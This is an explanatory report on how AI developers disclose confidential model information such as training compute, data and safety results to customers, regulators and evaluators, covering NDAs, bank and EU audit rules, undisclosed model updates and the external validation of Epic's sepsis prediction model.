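# How AI developers share confidential model information with customers and regulators

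## What developers keep confidential, and who else might be allowed to see it

An AI developer, the company that trains a model, knows far more about the model than outsiders do. Model-development information means facts about how the developer built, tested and secured the model, such as which data and how much computing power it used for training, how the model did on tests for dangerous abilities, and what protects the finished model from theft. Developers publish some of this information and withhold the rest because competitors could profit from it or because it could help someone do harm.

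A developer can show confidential material to chosen outsiders who must protect it, rather than publishing it or keeping it entirely secret. For example, a bank that builds on the developer's model may read the material under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the recipient promises to use information only for a stated purpose and not to pass it on. A public authority may have confidential regulator access, which is a right or permission to see information that it must protect from publication. Either reader may receive a document only after redaction, the removal of passages before a document is published or shared.

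### Training compute and its readers

Developers may keep confidential how much computing power they used to train a model. Engineers measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that chips perform. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP and how much electricity the training had consumed. In 2025 it disclosed neither, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

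Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, expects companies to treat the amount of compute used to train a model as commercially sensitive, because a competitor could use it to estimate the cost of training, a large share of which is compute, and to guess how well the model performs.

A customer that wants to adapt the model may also need to know its training compute to work out its own legal position. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider, with its own legal duties, once the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A customer that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it has to use a default threshold. According to the law firm Freshfields, the default is a third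 of 10²⁵ FLOP for models that pose systemic risk (roughly, harm that could spread across a whole society) and a third of 10²³ FLOP for all others. A customer that knows AI21's figure could use 2 × 10²³ FLOP on changes before becoming a provider, six times the default limit of about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

A regulator would compare the training compute with a threshold in the statute. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have systemic risk, and AI21's model falls well below that. The public could use the figure to estimate energy use and emissions, and to get some idea of what an upcoming model will be able to do.

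The competitor is the only one of these readers who takes something the developer could fairly call its own. The regulator may impose extra duties, which cost money, but trade-secret law is not meant to spare companies the cost of regulation. The case for confidential sharing rests on this difference, because giving the figure to the customer and the regulator while keeping it from rivals would preserve most of the benefit.

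### Commercial harm and misuse

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer's method for filtering training data can qualify, but the developer can lose the protection by emailing the method to customers with no conditions attached. This is one reason its lawyers will want an NDA first. Datasets are a clear example because, as Belfield points out, a company gains an advantage from good data that its competitors lack or do not know exists.

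Other information may be very useful to an attacker even if it is of little use to a competitor. For example, a full account of a data centre's defences shows where they are weak. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the more serious example of results from tests of whether a model can describe which biological agents are most hazardous and accessible, or explain how to acquire one.

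Who may read confidential material should depend on why it is confidential. A developer can safely share a cost figure with anyone who is discreet and does not compete with it. A file on biological capabilities is a hazard wherever a copy is stored, even in a government ministry, so the recipient's security matters more than its commercial interests.

Developers may also keep information confidential to avoid liability, a motive they have less reason to publicize. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) argues that they grew more secretive about training data partly for this reason. Belfield reports a related allegation that openness about datasets would expose scraped copyrighted works and give evidence to people who want to sue. Wan and colleagues describe a similar incentive to withhold safety results, because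 a company that reports a risk may make it easier for an injured customer to win in court. Since a dataset can be both a real trade secret and a legal risk, outsiders who aren't allowed to inspect it can't tell which reason is keeping it confidential.

### How much is public

The best measure of what developers publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile. (A foundation model is a large model that others can adapt to many uses.) The third edition, from 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. For example, a developer earns a point for disclosing how much compute the final training run used. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that went into the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use after release.

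The team approached 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on themselves, half as many as the year before. The team compiled reports on six more from public material, using an AI agent to help with the search. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their results or disclose more, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

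The 13 companies scored an average of 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Scores were lowest for the properties of training data, at 15%. Eight companies disclosed nothing about the size of their training data or its mix of languages and topics, gave no outsider access to it, and did not describe it well enough for anyone to rebuild it. The next-lowest scores were for data on how people use the models, at 25%, and compute, at 26%. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute used in the final training run. All 13 published their terms of use and a log of changes.

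Disclosure about testing is similarly uneven. Twelve companies published results on what their models can do, but only four assessed risks before release and reported the results at release. None adequately disclosed how much the training data overlaps with the test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a model can solve the questions or has memorized the answers.

The fall from an average of 58 in 2024 has drawn most of the attention, but Stanford University (2025) cautions that the criteria changed between the two editions. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the list of companies changed too. AI21 Labs' retreat on disclosing compute is better evidence of growing secrecy than the drop in the average, because it involves the same company and the same facts in two successive years. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*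 (2026) reports that the index was still in its third edition in October 2026, so the scores describe what companies disclosed about the models they were selling in the first half of 2025.

The index's scorers generally gave a company the point if it clearly explained that a contract forbade it to disclose the information, so the average score somewhat overstates how much is public. The index counts only public disclosure, so a company with a low score may still tell its large customers a good deal in private. Outsiders would hardly know, since only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they give anyone specialised access to their models and how many have it.

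IBM's score is some evidence that much of the secrecy protects nothing that needs protecting. IBM put the cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million and broke the sum down by stage, and Writer published a similar total. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends mainly on how much a company cares about it. That seems right for companies in the middle of the table, but less so for the market leaders. The developers of the models that probably took the most compute are also the most opaque about compute, and a cost figure for a leading model would be more useful to a rival than IBM's. The companies' case for secrecy looks weaker on security. Anthropic and Google have both cited security as a reason for not disclosing information on other indicators, yet both disclose how they prevent theft of their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

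When developers keep training details confidential, the consequences fall on whoever has to choose a model. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that buyers who cannot see how a model was trained go by its observed performance and whatever documentation exists, then rely on their own tests and on monitoring after installation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, says this shifts the burden from the provider to the institution that adopts the model. A large bank can handle that burden, but a town council probably cannot.

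### Proposals for graded disclosure

Under graded disclosure, the public gets a summary and selected readers get more. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about the most capable models, include this idea. The British and South Korean governments announced in May 2024 that 16 companies had agreed to the commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

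Under Commitment VII of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA), companies should be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments, unless this would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal ...". They should still share more detailed information with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate".

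The exceptions match the two reasons for secrecy, and under the proportionality test, commercial sensitivity alone does not justify withholding information. But the company itself applies the test. The commitment sets no deadline, does not list the documents to be shared, and does not require the recipient to keep anything secret. A "home government" is the government of the country where the company is headquartered, so a French hospital regulator has no clear claim to information about an American model.

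Compliance is hard to check as well. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Confidential sharing leaves no such public record, although under a further commitment, companies should explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Companies can also weaken voluntary promises. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments.

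Kolt and colleagues suggest who the trusted actors might be, sorting reports into three categories. Details of development and deployment, such as a model's architecture, compute, data and training methods, would go only to government. Reports on risks and harms, and on the measures against them, would go to government, other developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society. In cybersecurity, for instance, the list of training datasets and the locations of data centres would go only to government, while all three groups would receive the results of attempts to break into the developer's systems and full reports on any theft of model weights.

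To receive incident reports, a government body would need secure systems, technical competence, independence and the authority to act. Experts would need strong information security and knowledge that government lacks. Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, which would stop a company from learning from others' accidents while hiding its own. A report would describe the hazardous use but leave out the model's design. Competitors and experts might get a version without the developer's name.

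Under this scheme, developers would share commercially valuable material with the fewest recipients. Competitors and outside academics would see evidence that a model can help with a biological weapon, but not a list of the biology papers in its training data. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, and the arrangement suits a developer that worries about its rivals. One defence of it is that other developers need to know about a danger to look for it in their own models, and have no comparable need for details of how a model was trained. Kolt and colleagues also accept that a developer might show evidence of dangerous capabilities to some government bodies and not others. They concede that the categories overlap. Information about the latest techniques for making a model behave safely, for example, concerns both what the model can do and how to reduce its risks, so it is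 unclear whether other developers and experts should see it or only government. The scheme does not include customers among the recipients.

Belfield's list has eight entries, organized by item of information rather than by recipient. It concentrates on the period before training begins, when a government or an outside tester still has time to prepare.

| What the developer could share | Use to a recipient | Reason for caution |
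|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates of training | Testers and public services can plan | Rivals may time their own releases against it |
| Expected compute | Shows whether the model will cross a legal threshold | Reveals cost and likely performance |
| Description of the training data | Points to specific risks, such as biological ability | Reveals valuable datasets; may invite lawsuits |
| Expected capability and risk level | Gives warning of new dangers | Reveals likely performance and cost |
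| Plans for monitoring during training | Shows whether the developer would notice a surprise | May point to weaknesses in cybersecurity |
| Site, owner, power source and size of the computing cluster | Helps authorities protect it; allows estimates of emissions | Reveals cost; may attract attack |
| Physical, staff and cyber security | Shows whether the developer needs help | May guide an attacker |
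| Who will test the model, with what time and resources | Shows whether the testing is serious | Little, since companies tend to publish it later |

Several of these items are more useful to a regulator together. A regulator that received only a developer's prediction of a model's capability would have to take it on trust. If it also received the dates, compute and data, it could check them all against scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between the compute and data used to train a model and its performance. If the four figures fit those relationships, the regulator has some reason to believe them all; otherwise, it knows what to ask about.

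Belfield divides security information by reader. The public would learn whether the developer considers its protection sufficient, and the home government would learn the actual measures and the level they reach on a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND. For most of the commercially sensitive items, Belfield says that someone must weigh the drawbacks against the benefits but doesn't say who or how. The list works better as an agenda for a negotiation than as a rule. The objection that reporting would be a burden fails, because a company about to spend heavily on a training run already has all of this information.

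### What binds the recipient

An NDA is a contract that binds only those who sign it. The developer chooses whom to deal with and for what purpose, and if the recipient leaks, the developer's main remedy is to sue. A regulator's duty of confidentiality comes from law, which binds officials whether or not the developer trusts them. The law also sets the exceptions, such as when the authority must release a document to a citizen who asks for it. Regulators often have the power to demand the information and may be able to order changes based on what they read, while a customer can do little more than bargain or decline the deal. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a model or review the developer's evidence about its risks. Like customers, they usually get access by agreement with the developer, but the public benefits from their work only if they can report what they found.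 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that legal protection for such evaluators can lead to more disclosure than developers provide on their own. In the 2025 index, five of the 13 companies named the outside parties they had hired to assess risks.

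## Business customers: what a bank can learn under a non-disclosure agreement

Suppose a bank wants to use an outside developer's language model to help its staff assess loan applications. Its risk department will want to know what data the developer trained the model on, how often the model misreads a set of accounts, who can see the bank's prompts, and whether the developer will change the model after the bank has approved it. The developer may publish some of this information on its website, but it will probably ask the bank to sign a non-disclosure agreement before discussing the rest.

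An NDA limits what the bank may do with information, but it doesn't normally oblige the developer to provide any. The bank could sign one and receive only a single security report. Any right to more has to come from the service contract or from outside rules, such as the EU's 14-day deadline for answering downstream providers (companies that build a model into their own AI systems).

### The clauses of the agreement

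NDAs usually start by defining what counts as confidential. A developer wants the definition to cover everything it tells the bank, including remarks in meetings. The bank prefers to limit it to material marked as confidential, so that its staff know what they may repeat. Either way, the definition usually excludes information that is public, or that the bank already knew, lawfully got from someone else, or worked out for itself. The bank should make sure that this last exclusion covers its own test results. If it finds that the model underrates self-employed applicants, it will want to be free to tell its auditors, and perhaps other banks.

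The agreement also sets a permitted purpose, typically deciding whether to buy the service. A purpose that narrow would not allow the bank to use the material to build its own model, and the bank might need new permission to keep using it for monitoring after the purchase. Only employees and advisers who need the material for that purpose may read it, and the bank is usually liable if one of them leaks it. A bank that hires consultants to check its models has to make sure the clause covers them. Staff also have to keep the material out of other companies' chatbots, since pasting a developer's test results into a rival's model would disclose them to a third party.

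The duty of confidentiality often lasts two to five years, but for trade secrets it may last as long as they stay secret. A developer needs the longer period for something like a data-filtering method, which may still be valuable after five years. A test report on a model the developer has since withdrawn will probably have lost its value well before then.

The bank must return or destroy the material when the talks end or when the developer asks, and it may have to certify that it has done so. Banks usually negotiate an exception for automatic backups and for records they have to keep, so copies tend to remain after the deal ends. A bank that relied partly on a confidential report to approve a lending model will want to keep the report in case an examiner later asks why it approved the model.

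If a court orders the bank to hand over the material, the NDA normally requires the bank to warn the developer where the law allows, so that the developer can ask the court to limit the disclosure. Banks also ask to be allowed to show the material to their supervisors during routine examinations without notifying the developer. Without that exception, a bank might have to either breach the NDA or refuse an examiner's request.

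If the bank breaks the agreement, the developer can sue for damages or ask for an injunction, a court order to stop using or spreading the information. Damages are hard to calculate because the developer would have to show how much the leak cost it. An injunction works only against people within the court's jurisdiction, and it achieves little once the material is online.

### What supervisors expect of a model the bank cannot open

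How hard a bank presses a vendor for information depends partly on the bank's supervisors. For 15 years the main American guidance was SR 11-7, which covered model risk, the danger of losing money by relying on a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011. The agencies told banks to require evidence of how vendors had designed and tested their products, but accepted that a bank might not get to see the code.

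On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 and withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). In the new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold code, data or methodology that a bank would have for a model it built itself. They still call it sound practice for the bank to understand the vendor model's design, development data and performance.

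A bank can't fully understand data it has never seen, so it has to compensate by testing the model from outside. It can compare the model's predictions with what borrowers later did, or run a different model on the same applications and see where the two disagree. The agencies mention both methods. Neither would show whether the developer had trained the model on records from a single country, for example, though a bank might suspect this from the pattern of errors.

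The new guidance gives the bank little leverage over a developer. The agencies will not criticise a bank just for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence, because the agencies consider both new and fast-changing. The guidance therefore does not cover the language model in this example, though it does cover a conventional credit-scoring model from a vendor.

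The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the federal government's new term for AI. The framework sets out 16 components for examiners to consider, including vendor risk, and ties the strength of a bank's controls to the damage a failure could do. It creates no requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

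When a third party supplies the AI, examiners may look at changes to the model, notice of incidents, use of the bank's data and contractual responsibility, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. The bank stays accountable even if the model sits inside another vendor's software and the bank has no contract with the developer. Before the framework appeared, examiners were already questioning banks about AI vendors and subcontractors in routine examinations, as CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June. By October they also wanted to know whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank can't answer that without knowing whose model is inside the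 product it bought.

This pressure falls on the bank, because neither the guidance nor the framework obliges a developer to answer. The bank has to pass on the examiner's questions and hope that the developer values its business enough to respond. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) suggests that banks may come to judge AI providers' contracts by whether they supply what the banks need to show examiners, which would give developers a commercial reason to disclose more. If a developer refuses, the bank may still be able to buy from it. In guidance that it has since replaced, the OCC (2020) told banks that could not get all the information they wanted from a critical supplier to find other ways of analysing it, add controls and prepare for interruptions.

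### Audit rights in the European Union

A bank in the EU can demand more under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs how financial companies manage their dependence on technology and has applied since January 17, 2025 (Bird & Bird, *DORA*). Article 30 requires every contract between a bank and a technology supplier to describe the service, state where the supplier processes data, and commit the supplier to help with incidents and cooperate with the authorities (summarised in The Art of Service, *DORA-Art.30*).

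Contracts for services that support a critical or important function must also give the bank, anyone it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", as quoted in Advisera's *Article 30*. Other contract terms may not impede these rights, so an NDA can stop auditors from repeating what they read but cannot deny them access to it. If an audit would affect the rights of the supplier's other customers, the bank and supplier may agree on a different form of assurance. A model that helps decide most of a bank's loans could well support a critical function, while one that drafts internal memos probably would not.

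*Audit frequency limitations* (2025), published by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, explains that a supplier may not impose a maximum number of audits on a bank, and that a bank that has agreed to a limit must still be free to carry out an extra audit when it has doubts about the service.

The scope of "unrestricted" is less clear. *DORA 134* records that someone asked EIOPA, the EU's insurance regulator, how the word fits with a Finnish law that stops telecom operators from opening certain data to customers. EIOPA rejected the question because it cast doubt on the legal framework itself. An AI developer could raise a similar difficulty about logs that contain other customers' prompts. It could also argue that the audit right doesn't cover its training data, since Article 30 grants access as part of monitoring the supplier's performance, and DORA is about keeping services secure and running.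 The bank could reply that it can't judge a lending model's performance without knowing what the developer trained it on. The wording allows both readings, but the developer's seems to fit the law's purpose better.

If the European authorities have designated a supplier as critical, a lead overseer can demand its internal documents and inspect its premises without relying on the bank's contract, with periodic penalties for refusal, under provisions published on EUR-Lex. As a last resort, a bank's own supervisor can order the bank to stop using the service until the supplier has dealt with the risks.

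### What the developer sends

For a customer without such rights, the standard package mostly concerns security. For its commercial products, Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports, certificates for ISO 27001 (information security) and ISO 42001 (AI management), and a configuration for customers subject to American health-privacy law. Customers can request the documents through its trust portal. In June 2026, the *Anthropic* page on StackPosture, an online record of vendors' certifications, listed the SOC 2 report as available under an NDA.

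A SOC 2 report contains an independent auditor's opinion on a company's security controls, such as limits on who can log in to its systems. A Type I report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months, and includes the auditor's tests and any failures found. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, made its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) public. It contains the auditor's opinion, a statement by METR's management and a description of the platform METR uses for testing. *What Certifications Anthropic Holds*, a guide by the consultancy Claude Implementation, advises customers to spend most of their time on the tests and failures in a Type II report, and to check that the audit covers the services they are buying.

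From the documents it receives under a non-disclosure agreement, a bank can learn a good deal about who might see its prompts, but almost nothing about training data, the model's errors in reading accounts, or planned changes to the model. An ISO 42001 certificate shows that an auditor found a system for managing AI in place, but it contains no results for any particular model. A large bank may be able to negotiate for more information.

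### The arithmetic of leaks

A developer that sends the same document to many customers has to consider how likely it is that at least one of them will leak it. If, for example, each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that all *n* recipients keep it secret is 0.99ⁿ, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 10% with 10 recipients, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500. To reduce the risk for 500 recipients to 10%, each would need a yearly chance of leaking of only about 0.02%.

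The 1% is an assumption, and real leaks are not independent. If every customer stores the document with the same cloud company, one break-in could expose many copies. The harm also varies with the document. A leaked SOC 2 report might help an attacker a little, while a leaked training method could help every competitor. A developer can therefore reasonably send its security report to hundreds of customers and its training method to none, however trustworthy they are.

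The developer may also be unable to tell who leaked the information. It can hide a different mark in each copy, but retyping or paraphrasing the contents removes the mark. If the developer can't identify the source, it has nobody to sue for breach of contract. Even if it wins a case, competitors who have read the information will still know it.

### Competitors and small banks

Some customers are also competitors. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) recounts that in July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models under a clause against using them to build competing products. Press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking, which means comparing models on a common set of tests, among the concerns. A bank is a less obvious competitor, but a large one may train its own models, and a careful developer will ask about that before sharing details of its methods.

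These clauses may also hinder ordinary checks. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine developers' terms and counted six that restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms ban use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five have broader clauses about competing products, which could plausibly extend to benchmarking. That reading is somewhat broad, since a bank comparing two suppliers is not building a competing product. But a bank that wants to test Cohere's model against another should get written permission, even though American supervisors suggest such comparisons as one way to check models a bank can't look inside.

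A bank with three branches will normally have to accept a developer's standard terms. In a November 2025 request for comments, the OCC (2025) warned that consolidation among essential suppliers, including AI providers, can weaken the bargaining position of many community banks. A bank this small also falls well below the $30 billion threshold in the model-risk guidance, which spares it some work but means it can't easily tell a developer that its supervisor insists on an answer.

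### When the model changes and the document does not

Even a complete and accurate document describes the model only at one moment. Abraham and Bucknall studied what they call silent updates, changes that materially affect how a system behaves for its users but aren't publicly disclosed. A company can make such a change without retraining the model, by rewriting the standing instructions the model receives with every request, adjusting a safety filter, or sending some requests to a different model.

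Researchers scored nine companies that sell access to their own models through an API, the interface that lets customers' software call a model. The scorecard had 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in total, about topics such as version names, change logs and notice before a model is retired. One researcher assigned the scores using public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score. The two also tried to match each company's latest safety evaluation to the model the company was serving to customers.

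The companies averaged 16.4 points, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

| Practice | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Put a version or date in model names | 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
| Document a fixed version that customers can keep using | 5 |
| State which exact version a general model name currently points to | 2 |
| Name the exact version they tested for safety | 1 |
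| Let an outsider confirm that the model in service is the one they tested | 0 |

Only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and Abraham and Bucknall gave it partial credit because some of its figures came from other internal versions. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 used general model names, so a customer calling a dated version could not tell whether the results applied to it. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months. A bank that approved a model under a name like that could later be running a different one without changing anything.

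When a bank buys a model through a cloud company, the model's behavior also depends on how that company runs it. The study also covered seven services that host models, including Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's. Microsoft's service turns on a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have, so the same model can behave differently depending on where the bank buys it. Numerical precision can also affect a model's output, but only one host, Together AI, disclosed the precision at which it runs each model.

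The study measured only public disclosure. Developers may tell large customers about changes in private, and a zero in the table does not mean that a company tests its models badly. Technical limits are unlikely to explain the gap, because Replicate, another of the hosts, identifies each deployment by a hash, a code computed from its contents. A customer who records the hash can check months later whether the model is identical to the one it tested.

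Without such a fingerprint, the bank has to negotiate for notice of model changes. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out that vendors may alter their models while old contracts stay in force, and suggests an addendum covering material changes, audit rights and liability. This protection is weak because the developer will usually decide what "material" means. Abraham and Bucknall would replace the word with measurable triggers. The developer would have to retest the model after a large shift in ability, provide new documentation if its answers to a fixed set of prompts drifted, and log any change to a component such as a filter.

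The bank would have to trust the developer to report a changed filter, but it could check for drift itself by running the same few hundred old loan applications through the model every month and comparing the answers. If the answers shifted by more than the model's usual variation, the bank would know to ask the developer what had changed.

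## Hospitals: documentation for clinical software, and the sepsis model that underperformed

Many American hospitals have relied on the developer's documents to judge a model they cannot look inside, and a few have tested the model on their own patients. The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before their staff would notice sepsis on their own. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

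Epic's sepsis model uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that converts a weighted sum of facts about the patient into a risk. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and checked it on data from 405,000 patient encounters. The model was proprietary, but customers received an information sheet that rated its ability to tell patients with sepsis from those without at 76% or better, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* gives the range as 76% to 83%.

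### The 2021 test at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They reviewed the records of 27,697 adults, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. They identified these cases by combining federal surveillance criteria with a second definition, which required diagnosis codes plus signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of one another.

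The researchers measured an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, while Epic had told its customers to expect 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

A hospital also has to choose the score at which the software raises an alert. Wong and colleagues found that with a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18% of all stays) and missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67% of all sepsis cases). It caught the other 843, so about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. In 660 of those cases, staff gave antibiotics in time anyway. That leaves 183 patients whom an alert might have helped, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

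Epic replied that accuracy measurements and information on the model's training were available on its UserWeb, a site for customers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he considered its definition of sepsis, which was based on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A model can accurately predict which patients will be billed for sepsis without detecting the condition early enough to change their treatment.

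The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score may rise because the doctor has acted. A test that counts those scores as predictions overstates how well the model predicts sepsis.

Results at other hospitals varied, and some differed from Michigan's. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version. The top of that range matches Epic's best figure and the bottom is slightly worse than chance, so no single number on an information sheet could have been right for every hospital. In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial published with the Michigan study, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) called for outside validation of proprietary models before hospitals adopt them widely.

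### The second version

Epic released a second version in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The new version replaced the formula with many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Epic also trained it to predict Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines suspected infection with organ dysfunction, and let each hospital adjust the model using its own past patients' records.

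Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The old version kept running in the background so they could compare the two on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Two Epic employees told the researchers in a video meeting that the company's own figure was 0.83 to 0.86, which this time was about right.

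For comparison, they set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
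| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more than the intended 40% of cases. MetroHealth had the best AUC, yet a larger share of its alerts were false than at Oregon, because sepsis was rarer there. If *s* is the share of sepsis cases the model catches, *c* the share of other patients it correctly leaves alone, and *p* the share of patients with sepsis, the share of alerts that are right is

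*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

At MetroHealth, sensitivity was 0.60, specificity was 0.96 and the sepsis rate was 0.018, which means about 20% of alerts were right. With Oregon's sepsis rate of 0.064 and the same sensitivity and specificity, about half would have been right. A developer can report the AUC in its documentation, but the hospital has to supply the sepsis rate, and sensitivity and specificity also vary between hospitals.

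The results probably overstate the model's performance. All four systems had adjusted it to their own patients, so the study did not test how well it works unadjusted. The alerts were already live, and may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis, although the overall rate of sepsis did not change. On Epic's advice, the team also ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet. This excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of the total. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

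By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### What HTI-1 made developers tell their users

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) created a standard form of documentation in December 2023 with a rule called HTI-1. The department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the requirements for certified health-record software, which hospitals need for some Medicare programs. In 2024, 99% of hospitals had a certified system, according to The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

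From January 2025, developers that chose to include predictive tools in certified health records software had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool, often called a model card. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the rule covered any technology that learns relationships from training data to produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. This includes a sepsis score or an estimate of whether a patient will return to hospital. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the rule the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

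The main kinds of attribute appear in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) and in Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a blog about medicine and AI.

| Kind of attribute | What a hospital could learn about a sepsis model |
|---|---|
| Origin | Who built the model and who paid for it |
| Purpose | What the score means, which patients it is for, and which uses are out of scope |
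| Inputs | Whether it uses demographic data, social circumstances or health assessments |
| Training | What data the developer trained and tested it on |
| Risks | Known dangers and limits |
| Validation | How the developer checked it and how well it performed |
| Upkeep | How the developer would monitor and update it |

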